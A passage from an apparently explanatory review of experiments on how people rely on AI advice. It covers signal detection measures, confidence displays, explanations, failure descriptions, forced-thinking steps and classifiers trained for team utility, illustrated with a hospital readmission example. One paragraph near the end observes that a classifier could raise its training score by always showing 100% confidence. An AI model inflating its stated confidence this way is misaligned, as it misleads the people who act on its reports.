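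The theory imagines that every recommendation leaves the doctor with an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but the two overlap. The doctor accepts whatever exceeds some cutoff. If *H* is the share of right advice the doctor accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

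The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make on the doctor is *d′*, and a value of 0 means the doctor cannot tell right advice from wrong. The cutoff is *c*, and a negative value means the doctor leans towards accepting advice. The table applies these measures to the 40 disagreements and adds a more cautious Doctor C.

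| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Switching rate | *d′* | *c* | Final decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 20 of 25 (80%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 65% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 79 |
| Doctor B | 16 of 25 (64%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 65% | −0.07 | −0.39 | 71 |
| Doctor C | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 45% | 1.09 | 0.29 | 77 |

Doctors A and C are equally good at recognising right advice, but Doctor A accepts advice more readily, which helps a little here because the advice is right in most disagreements. Doctor B switches as often as Doctor A, but is no more likely to switch when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Even with the ideal cutoff for accepting advice, Doctor A would get only about 79 decisions right. To improve further, Doctor A would have to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

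Looking at both rates changes how we interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They analysed data from 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a classifier that was wrong on half of them. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the classifier.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 30% | 39% |
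| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 69% |
| Wrong advice accepted when the first answer was right | 28% | 31% |

People without explanations accepted 30% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice, so it looks as if they usually kept their first answer whatever the advice was. Schemmer and colleagues instead took people's rejection of 72% of the wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it. With highlighted words, the gap between the two acceptance rates grew to about 8 percentage points. This may be a real improvement, but the averages are too imprecise to be sure.

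*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with similar examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only highlighted features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. This pattern looks more like a change in people's readiness to accept the AI's advice. Reporting only the first result would have made the examples look like a success.

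A combined score can also hide a failure to override wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measured the share of trials in which people accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised that share by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. The advice was usually right, so people could gain that much just by accepting more of it. They overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

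### Faces, guidance and attitudes to AI

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face came with guidance attributed to either an AI system or other people. The researchers had made up the guidance, and it was right for exactly half of the faces.

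Participants' answers matched the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues concluded that people used the guidance strategically, but anyone with some ability to judge faces will agree more often with right guidance than with wrong guidance, even without reading it. In an earlier study, people without guidance were right about 67% of the time. At that accuracy, participants who ignored the guidance would have matched it on about 27 faces where it was right and 13 where it was wrong. The guidance therefore seems to have added about four matches in each set of 40 faces, and overall accuracy was 66%, about the same as in the earlier study.

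Pearson and colleagues also calculated *d′*, but they used it to measure how well people told real faces from artificial ones, not right guidance from wrong. They found that among people who received AI guidance, those with more favourable attitudes to AI had a lower *d′*. Among those who received human guidance, trust in other people was not associated with a lower *d′*.

One likely explanation is that people who liked AI gave its guidance more weight. Guidance that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question contains no information, so giving it any weight can only make answers worse. Participants who said they always used the guidance were 8 percentage points less accurate than those who said they ignored it. The same favourable attitude might have helped if the guidance had been right 90% of the time.

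Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be especially likely to bias people. Their evidence for this is limited, because participants followed AI and human guidance about equally often and were about equally accurate with each. The questionnaires also differed, since one was about attitudes to AI and the other was about whether people in general are honest.

### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

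Signal detection measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, but not how well anyone could have done with the same information. Guo and colleagues use their ideal decision-maker to find that best possible performance. It also sees the person's first answer and chooses between it and the recommendation.

Suppose Doctor A can see that some patients' records have gaps. The classifier is right in 23 of the 24 disagreements about patients with complete records, but in only 2 of the 16 about patients with incomplete records.

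| Decision-maker | Disagreements in which they switch | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the classifier | 40 | 75 |
| Doctor A | 26 | 79 |
| Ideal, but has to switch as often as Doctor A | 26 | 85.5 |
| Ideal | 24 | 87 |

The ideal decision-maker switches for every patient with a complete record and for nobody else. One who has to switch 26 times must also accept two recommendations for patients with gaps, at an expected cost of 1.5 right decisions. Guo and colleagues divide the losses by the most that combining the two sources could gain, here 87 − 75, or 12 decisions:

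reliance loss = (87 − 85.5)/12 = 13%

discrimination loss = (85.5 − 79)/12 = 54%

Doctor A achieves the remaining third of the possible gain. A hospital would gain little by persuading Doctor A to accept slightly less advice, but it could gain much more by teaching the doctor to check for gaps in the record.

The framework also avoids a contradiction in the usual method, which compares how often people accept wrong advice with how often they override right advice. Doctor B accepts wrong advice 20 times and overrides right advice 9 times, which suggests too much acceptance. Yet accepting all the advice would have raised the number of right decisions from 71 to 75. By Guo and colleagues' definition, Doctor B's switching rate is only slightly too high, at 65% against an ideal 60%. Most of the loss comes from switching on the wrong patients.

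Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from a law school admission test and suspected that explanations made them rely on it too much. People did accept the advice too often, but this lowered their performance very little, and most of the loss came from misjudging which recommendations to accept. In another, by Lai and Tan, the classifier was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgments, so the experiment had little chance of showing synergy. In the third, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people with advice did better than people alone when they gave probabilities, but not when they gave yes-or-no answers.

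It is hard to work out how well the ideal decision-maker would do. If every case is unique, as with hotel reviews, a calculation that treats the collected data as the full set of possible cases assumes the ideal decision-maker knows every answer. In the hospital example, this would raise the benchmark from 87 to 90 and make the doctor's discrimination look worse. Guo and colleagues used this generous benchmark for their main results, then grouped similar cases to get a more cautious one, and reached the same conclusions.

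### What participants could have known

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers should judge decisions by the information people had. In an example similar to theirs, a person who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. An experiment cannot show that participants are biased if it doesn't give them enough information to work out the best decision.

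In the main example, participants decide whether to book flights with the help of a program that predicts delays. They are told that the program is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are delayed. Suppose it is 80% accurate for both delayed and punctual flights. If half of all flights are delayed, a flight predicted to be late has an 80% chance of being late. If only 10 in 100 are delayed, the program flags 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 punctual ones, so the chance is only 31%. Participants can also see the program's confidence in each prediction, but are not told exactly what that number means. Someone who often follows wrong predictions might simply have misjudged how often flights are delayed.

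Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, people's answers could be right or wrong, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and 3 of those did so only in some conditions. Only 7 clearly judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay.

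The objection applies to newer work too. Pearson and colleagues did not tell participants that the guidance was right only half the time, and paid everyone a flat £5. Schemmer and colleagues paid for right answers but did not tell participants how accurate the classifier was. Its accuracy was 86% in general and 50% on the reviews chosen for the study. Participants in both studies could reasonably expect useful advice.

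When participants do have enough information, Hullman and colleagues distinguish four ways to fall short of the ideal:

1. Starting with the wrong belief, for example about how common delays are.
2. Misreading the information on the screen.
3. Revising the belief too much or too little in response to it.
4. Choosing badly given the resulting belief, perhaps through inattention.

An experiment that falls short of this standard can still show that advice helps. If researchers randomly give some people advice and those people are more accurate than the others, the advice helped. But the researchers can't say that people without it were deciding badly.

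Doctors also have knowledge that the experimenter didn't give them. Hullman and colleagues account for this by recording each person's own prediction and treating the task as a choice between that prediction and the classifier's, as Guo and colleagues do.

### Why trust questionnaires and behaviour diverge

Asking doctors how far they rely on the classifier is much easier than recording two answers for every patient, but what they say may only partly reflect what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the questionnaire accounted for only about 18% of the variation between people in how often they followed it.

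One reason for the gap is that questionnaires usually measure trust in the system as a whole, while people decide case by case whether to follow its advice. A doctor who thinks the classifier is 80% accurate may rate it highly and still override it whenever they are 90% sure of their own judgment. Time pressure and fear of blame also affect decisions without necessarily affecting trust. Raees and Papangelis add that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, which is no evidence of what they would do if it disagreed.

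Even an accurate measure of trust would not show whether trust improved decisions. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the classifier more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning they accepted more of both its correct and its incorrect advice. Highlighting words raised relative AI reliance but had no measurable effect on trust, so a hospital that tested the highlighting with a trust questionnaire would have missed its effect.

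### What researchers measure

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Most of the experiments used several measures.

| Measure | Experiments using it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switching rate | 8 |
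| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 5 |

More experiments measured overreliance than underreliance, so harm from ignoring good advice is easier to miss. The review left out experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these figures probably overstate how well the field as a whole measures reliance.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, people made their own judgment before seeing the advice, although many workplaces show the advice straight away. Twenty also used lay people, mostly online workers, and about a third simulated the AI system instead of using a real one. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis and loan approval to mazes and identifying birds. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tasks in more detail and concludes that research largely overlooks realistic decisions.

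Few of the experiments followed people long enough to see their reliance change. A hospital that measures its doctors' reliance only once, in the week the classifier arrives, would also miss this change, because the doctors would not yet have seen where the classifier fails.

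## Tell people when to trust the classifier

Doctors who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones will gain little from just becoming more sceptical. More information or a different order of work might help. The table shows what a hospital could try with the readmission classifier.

| Method | What the doctor sees or does |
|---|---|
| Confidence value | "Readmission, 70% confident" |
| Comparison of likely accuracy | "On patients like this, the classifier is right about 70% of the time and you about 85%" |
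| Explanation | The entries in the record that most influenced the prediction |
| Description of failures | "The classifier is often wrong about older patients" |
| Training with examples | Practice on past patients chosen to show where the classifier fails |
| Forced thinking | Enters a judgment, waits, or presses a button before seeing the recommendation |

### Confidence values

The simplest method is to show the classifier's confidence next to each recommendation. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this with 72 online workers, who predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, gaining 5 cents for each right final answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one. After making their own prediction, they could keep it or use the model's.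 Half of them also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

Workers who weren't shown the model's confidence used its prediction about equally often whether that confidence was high or low. Those who were shown it used the prediction much more when confidence was above 80%, even if they had to decide whether to use the prediction before seeing it. The display therefore helped workers adjust their trust to the model's confidence, as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate.

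The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both the workers and the model. The workers were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. On a yes-or-no question, the model was therefore right in more than half of the disagreements at every level. Workers who kept their own answers because the model's confidence was low would have done better on average by switching. Switching was also a good idea when the model's confidence was high, but there were few disagreements in those cases.

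Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage by training a second model without data on marital status, which the workers could see. This made no clear difference. The second model was still 83% accurate on test data, compared with 84% for the full model, so knowing marital status added little to accuracy.

Confidence values should be more useful in the readmission example, because the doctor is better than the classifier on the older patients, for whom the display shows only 70% confidence.

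### Comparing the classifier's likely accuracy with the person's

A low confidence value is a reason to doubt the classifier, but the doctor might do even worse on the same patient. People often misjudge this. In Kelly and colleagues' trivia experiment, for example, workers barely changed their estimates of their own ability after seeing their scores. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, used a program to estimate each person's chance of being right on each case:

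1. The person judges 20 cases without help.
2. The program finds simple rules that would produce those judgments, such as "predict a high income for managers with a degree".
3. The person corrects any rules that don't match how they decide.
4. For each new case, the program looks up similar past cases with known answers and works out how often the person's rules get them right. The most similar cases count most.

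If the rules are right on eight of ten equally similar cases, the person's estimated chance of being right is 80%. The program then compares that estimate with the model's confidence.

Ma and colleagues tried three ways of using the comparison, again with income predictions. They analysed results from 289 people, who each judged 20 further cases. The model alone was right 70% of the time.

| Help with the 20 cases | Final accuracy |
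|---|---|
| None | 72.1% |
| Recommendation with the model's confidence | 72.0% |
| Recommendation with both estimates | 75.8% |
| Recommendation, but own judgment first if the person was likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| Explanation of the prediction, with the recommendation itself hidden if the person was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

People in the last three groups did better mainly because they followed fewer wrong recommendations. The gain over confidence values alone was less than one extra right answer in 20 cases, and it was statistically significant only for the group that sometimes judged first. But when the recommendation was hidden, people couldn't benefit from it if it was right.

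The method depends on how well the rules describe the person. If a doctor knows that a patient never takes the prescribed tablets but the record doesn't show it, rules based on the record will underestimate the doctor's accuracy on that patient. Ma and colleagues worry more that a physician will see an estimate that is too high and become falsely confident.

### Explanations

An explanation shows what most influenced a recommendation and is meant to help people notice bad reasons and override it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a follow-up with only nine workers, who saw a bar chart of how each fact about a person had affected the prediction. They used the model about equally often at every confidence level, as did workers who saw no extra information.

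Earlier studies had reported that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in those studies the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, often by a wide margin. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. With a gap that large, anything that makes people accept more advice will improve their results, even if they can't tell good advice from bad.

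Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 online workers they recruited either judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. After each answer, the workers learned whether it was right. Those judging reviews earned 5 cents for each right answer, plus a bonus if they got more than 90% right. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, so workers could not earn the bonus by simply following it.

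On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI reached 88%, which is not a meaningful difference. In the other two tasks, every group with advice also did better than people or the AI alone, and explanations brought no clear further improvement. Since every group with advice saw the confidence values, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from them.

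Splitting the results by whether the AI was right shows why the explanations didn't help. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less there because its mistakes were easy to spot.

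They also tried showing the case for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was below about 89%. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but were no more accurate overall. Doubting a recommendation helps only if the person can find the right answer, and participants also had to catch the few mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

The AI was wrong on only one of the 25 beer reviews above the confidence cutoff and on seven of the 25 below it. Someone who accepted every recommendation above the cutoff and judged the rest alone, with 82% accuracy, would be right on 89% of all the reviews, assuming that those below the cutoff were no harder than average for people. People who were shown confidence values were also right on 89%.

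People still liked good explanations. Bansal and colleagues replaced the AI's highlights with phrases picked by a person, and showed both sides when the AI was unsure. In the beer task, 70% of participants who saw these explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence values. A hospital that asked its doctors whether they found explanations useful could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the explanations were working.

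### Evidence that people can check

Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments suggest that explanations reduce overreliance when they make a recommendation much easier to check. To check a factual claim, people need something to compare it with. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict and its percentage certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents on which the model had based each verdict, then choose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

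One group also saw the model's reasons for its verdict, and another saw reasons for its certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents. The third group saw no reasons.

| | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for certainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

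The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, and they mostly reflect how willing people were to use the verdict. In each group, *d′*, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was about 1.0. So the explanations neither helped people recognise wrong verdicts nor misled them, although people who were given explanations opened fewer documents.

Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to outside pages, only 10–28% clicked on them. Warren and colleagues think participants used the documents more because they were on the same screen. They also believe the documents protected people from being misled by explanations. This is plausible, but the study couldn't test it because every group had the documents.

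Two features of the experiment make its results harder to apply elsewhere. Participants gave up nothing by choosing "Do more research", while a doctor who wants to look further has to find the time. And in a pilot version, where people judged whether each claim was true, they often read the documents and ignored the AI, so Warren and colleagues changed the question to make them consider the AI. If people can settle a question from the evidence in a few minutes, they may not need a recommendation.

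Evidence can also mislead. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### Descriptions of where the classifier fails

An explanation concerns one recommendation, and people have to work out for themselves whether it signals a mistake. A developer who has tested the classifier may already know which groups of cases it gets wrong, and can tell users. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such statements behaviour descriptions. They recommend keeping them few and short, limiting them to common or serious failures, and making clear what the user should do. They also explain that developers may leave known failures unfixed because a fix can require data that is expensive or hard to find, and may cause new mistakes elsewhere.

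Each of their 225 online participants judged 30 cases in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. For each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and descriptions.

| Cases | AI right | Description shown |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary cases | 19 | No |
| 5 from a weak group, such as very short reviews | 2 | Yes |
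| 5 from a weaker group, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks | 1 | Yes |

A description might state that the model was 20% accurate on this type of case, or that it confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

People with the AI and descriptions did better than people working alone by about 14 percentage points on the reviews and 8 on the birds. They gained nothing on the satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. Only the bird task showed synergy. People with descriptions did not do significantly better overall on any of the three tasks than people who saw only the AI's answers, but each group had at most 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

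The description helped most clearly with two similar woodpecker species. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on them than people working alone, because they followed its mistakes. People who also saw the description avoided this.

The hotel reviews show that a person can know a classifier is unreliable and still not know what to do. The question had only two possible answers, so an AI that is right 20% of the time is useful because the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed the AI's answer whenever a description appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews. Accepting every answer would have got 22 right, and the average participant with descriptions got fewer than that. On the two weak groups, participants with descriptions did no better than those without. Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the descriptions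 didn't make clear enough what people should do. An instruction to choose the opposite answer might have worked better.

On the reviews, people given descriptions seem to have gained mostly on the ordinary cases, which had no description. On those cases, they beat people working alone by about 20 points, compared with 13 or 14 for people who saw only the AI's answers. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more dependable once people can attribute its mistakes to a few known groups. This would matter if it holds up, because the doctor in the readmission example also needs to accept more of the recommendations for younger patients.

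Descriptions work only for failures that somebody has found and can put into words. Hussein Mozannar, Arvind Satyanarayan and David Sontag proposed a training method that starts from examples instead. According to Cabrera et al. and Ma et al., a program finds clusters of similar cases around the classifier's failures. The person works through selected examples and writes a rule for where the classifier goes wrong. In the hospital, a doctor might see the classifier fail on several patients who live alone and write "don't trust it for people without help at home".

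Training people on selected examples could teach them in an hour what might take months to learn from ordinary work, and it could reveal failures that the developers had overlooked. But the choice of examples matters a great deal. The readmission classifier is correct for 70% of older patients, so a doctor trained mostly on its failures would think it much worse than it is.

### Requiring thought before showing the advice

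People often ignore explanations and descriptions when they are busy. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they decide. Hospitals use steps such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis to prevent errors. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice. People had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

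The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

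| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, and people with a forcing step followed it 48% of the time. The forcing step reduced overreliance, but people would still have done much better on those meals without any advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with a forcing step also made less use of good advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing step picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once.

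People rated the systems with a forcing step as more complex. They also trusted those systems slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but these differences were too small to be sure of. The link between liking and overreliance was clearer across individuals, as people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A hospital that picks the version its doctors like best might get the one that leads to the most overreliance.

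Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. Among those who said they enjoyed hard thinking, it raised the share of fully correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove, so the evidence that forcing favours people who enjoy hard thinking is mixed.

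Forced thinking also takes time. If a doctor's time costs $2 a minute and a prevented mistake is worth $400, as in the earlier example, a 30-second wait for each of 1,000 patients costs $1,000. The wait would have to prevent at least three mistakes to be worthwhile. That is a small number for 1,000 patients, but in the meal experiment forced thinking prevented almost no mistakes overall.

### When to show the advice

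*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested similar ideas with a much more accurate AI. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from a real face-recognition program that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Three experiments, with about 80 people each, compared showing all the information at once with showing some of it later. None of the changes significantly affected overall accuracy.

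In one experiment, people could ask for the program's answer. They asked for 27% of the pairs of faces, apparently when they were unsure, and then followed the answer more often than people who saw it automatically. In another, everyone saw the program's answer and could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. People asked for the score only 13% of the time and then followed the answer less often. They probably asked because they already doubted the answer, and a score without reasons did little to change their minds.

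In the last experiment, people judged each pair first and saw the program's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They switched to it in 59% of the cases where it was right and 16% of those where it was wrong, so they were fairly good at telling the difference. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying the advice can reduce overreliance, at the cost of more underreliance. For this experiment, that is true only if one leaves out the pairs on which the person and the program agreed from the start. Counting every pair gives the opposite result:

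| | Advice shown at once | Advice shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer went against a right prediction | 6% | 4% |
| Final answer matched a wrong prediction | 28% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Some of the people who matched a wrong prediction had made the same mistake themselves and never saw the advice. On their own, people made the same mistake as the program on 26% of the pairs it got wrong. Learning that the program disagreed with them therefore misled people more than seeing its answer at once, which misled them very little. Each participant saw only three wrong predictions per condition, so these percentages are rough, but the difference was statistically significant.

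People can also add little to a program this accurate. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 92.5% of the time, and the best group in the experiment barely did better. Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying advice where a wrong acceptance would be dangerous, as at passport control, and showing it at once where speed matters more.

### What the pooled studies show

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 74 studies that compared people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The studies contained 370 comparisons, on tasks from classifying images to writing code. Berger, Burton and colleagues summarise the results and re-analyse the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026).

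On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Neither confidence values nor explanations accounted for the differences between studies. This fits the individual experiments, in which confidence values and explanations changed how much people relied on advice without reliably improving their decisions.

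Berger and colleagues think the studies gave people too little chance to learn. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the right answer as they went along. To see whether this mattered, the researchers compared results using Hedges' *g*:

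*g* = (performance of person with AI − performance of the better one alone) / standard deviation

A positive *g* means synergy, where people with AI do better than either does alone. A *g* of −0.31 means that people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary.

| Conditions | Comparisons | *g* | 95% interval |
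|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In studies that gave explanations without feedback, people working with the AI did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. In studies that gave both, the estimated difference was positive, but the interval included zero. Feedback made no detectable difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that an explanation gives people clues about when the AI is reliable, but people need to see outcomes to learn what the clues mean.

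That makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the studies gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the ones with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. One of the ten is the experiment with beer reviews, book reviews and law school questions, in which Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's. Matching makes synergy easier to achieve, and they found it with and without explanations. When Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, one at a time, the direction of the results stayed the same. But with only 24 comparisons in the most important group, a few unusual studies could have a large influence.

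Feedback alone is not enough. Zhang and colleagues told workers after every case whether they and the model had been right, but the workers still did no better than the model on cases where its confidence was low. They had little knowledge that the model lacked, so they could learn little about when to override it.

Doctors do have such knowledge, but in ordinary work they learn the outcomes late, and the care programme may have changed them. A hospital could avoid both problems by having doctors practise on the records of patients discharged before the programme began. For each record, the doctor would make a judgment, see the recommendation with its confidence and explanation, and then immediately learn the patient's outcome. With 50 older patients instead of ten, the chance that the classifier would still look at least 90% accurate on that group falls from 15% to less than 0.1%.

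## Choose which recommendations to give

Confidence values, explanations and training for doctors are meant to change how doctors use a classifier's advice. A hospital can also adapt the advice to the doctor. It can train the classifier to improve the doctor and classifier's combined results instead of the classifier's own accuracy, or keep the existing classifier and hide recommendations that are likely to do that doctor more harm than good.

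### Train the classifier for the team

Suppose a developer offers the hospital a specialised readmission classifier that is better on younger patients and worse on older ones.

| | Current classifier | Specialised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right on younger patients | 95% | 98% |
| Right on older patients | 70% | 60% |
| Right on all patients | 85% | 82.8% |
| Right decisions with the doctor, per 1,000 | 910 | 928 |
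| Team utility per case | 0.60 | 0.672 |

The specialised classifier is less accurate, but the doctor makes better decisions with it. The doctor overrides the recommendations for older patients, so the classifier's extra mistakes on them don't affect the decisions, and the doctor benefits from all 18 extra correct recommendations for younger patients. But if the doctor is in a hurry and accepts more than 45% of the recommendations for older patients, the current classifier becomes the better choice.

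Developers usually train a classifier with log-loss, a score that rewards it for giving the right answer a high probability on every case. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal and colleagues replaced log-loss with expected team utility. When the classifier's confidence is above the person's threshold for accepting its recommendation, the score is (1 + β) × (probability given to the right answer) − β. When its confidence is below the threshold, the score is fixed at the utility of the person solving the case themselves.

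They tried this on two artificial datasets and four real ones, using the always-right simulated person from their test of the threshold (β = 1, λ = 0.5). This person accepts recommendations at 75% confidence and gets a utility of 0.5 per case by working everything out. The table shows results for simple linear classifiers before and after the change of score. Realised utility is the utility the person gets once decisions turn out right or wrong.

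| Dataset | Classifier's accuracy | Expected utility | Realised utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 (artificial) | 0.858 → 0.693 | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Moons (artificial) | 0.885 → 0.865 | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| Deaths in hospital (MIMIC) | 0.881 → 0.877 | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| German credit | 0.754 → 0.739 | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| FICO credit | 0.729 → 0.482 | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
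| Reoffending | 0.669 → 0.499 | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

Expected utility rose on five of the six datasets, but realised utility fell on five. Small neural networks gave a similar result. On all four real datasets, with either kind of classifier, the person earned less after the new training than before it.

The two measures differ because expected utility depends on the classifier's confidence, while realised utility depends only on whether the decision was right. For example, a recommendation with 80% confidence that is right 80% of the time scores 0.6 when it is right and −0.6 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. A person who accepts it gains 1 four times out of five and loses 1 the other time, for an average of 0.6. Working the case out earns 0.5, which is more than 0.36 but less than 0.6, so the training score is higher when the case is left to the person, even though accepting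 the recommendation would be better. The same happens at any calibrated confidence between 75% and about 85%.

This may be what went wrong on the FICO data, where all of the new classifier's predictions became low-confidence and the person had to work out every case. The same seems to have happened on the reoffending data, since both utilities ended at exactly 0.5.

A classifier can also raise its score by exaggerating its confidence. One that is right 80% of the time would raise its average from 0.36 to 0.6 by always showing 100%. Above the threshold, expected utility therefore discourages calibrated confidence, although Bansal and colleagues describe it as doing the opposite.

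Training for team utility is also difficult in practice, because small changes to the classifier don't affect the score in the override region, so the training procedure has no signal for which way to adjust. An untrained classifier is unsure about almost everything, and Bansal and colleagues found that training from that starting point made no progress. They had to start from the most accurate classifier instead.

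Bansal and colleagues searched exhaustively through linear classifiers that used only two features to find out whether poor training explained the falls in realised utility. The mismatch remained. Searching directly for the highest realised utility improved it by 0.005 on hospital deaths and 0.007 on reoffending, but slightly worsened it on the two credit datasets because the chosen classifiers did not generalise to new cases. There may be more to gain when people are less accurate. On the FICO data, the gain in expected utility was 0.013 for a person who is always right and 0.133 for one who is right 80% of the time, but Bansal and colleagues don't report the realised utility for less accurate people. They did not test any of these classifiers with real users.

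### When disagreement costs trust

The specialised readmission classifier makes more mistakes on older patients, and the calculation treats those mistakes as harmless. But they may do harm if the doctor notices them and begins to distrust the classifier on younger patients too.

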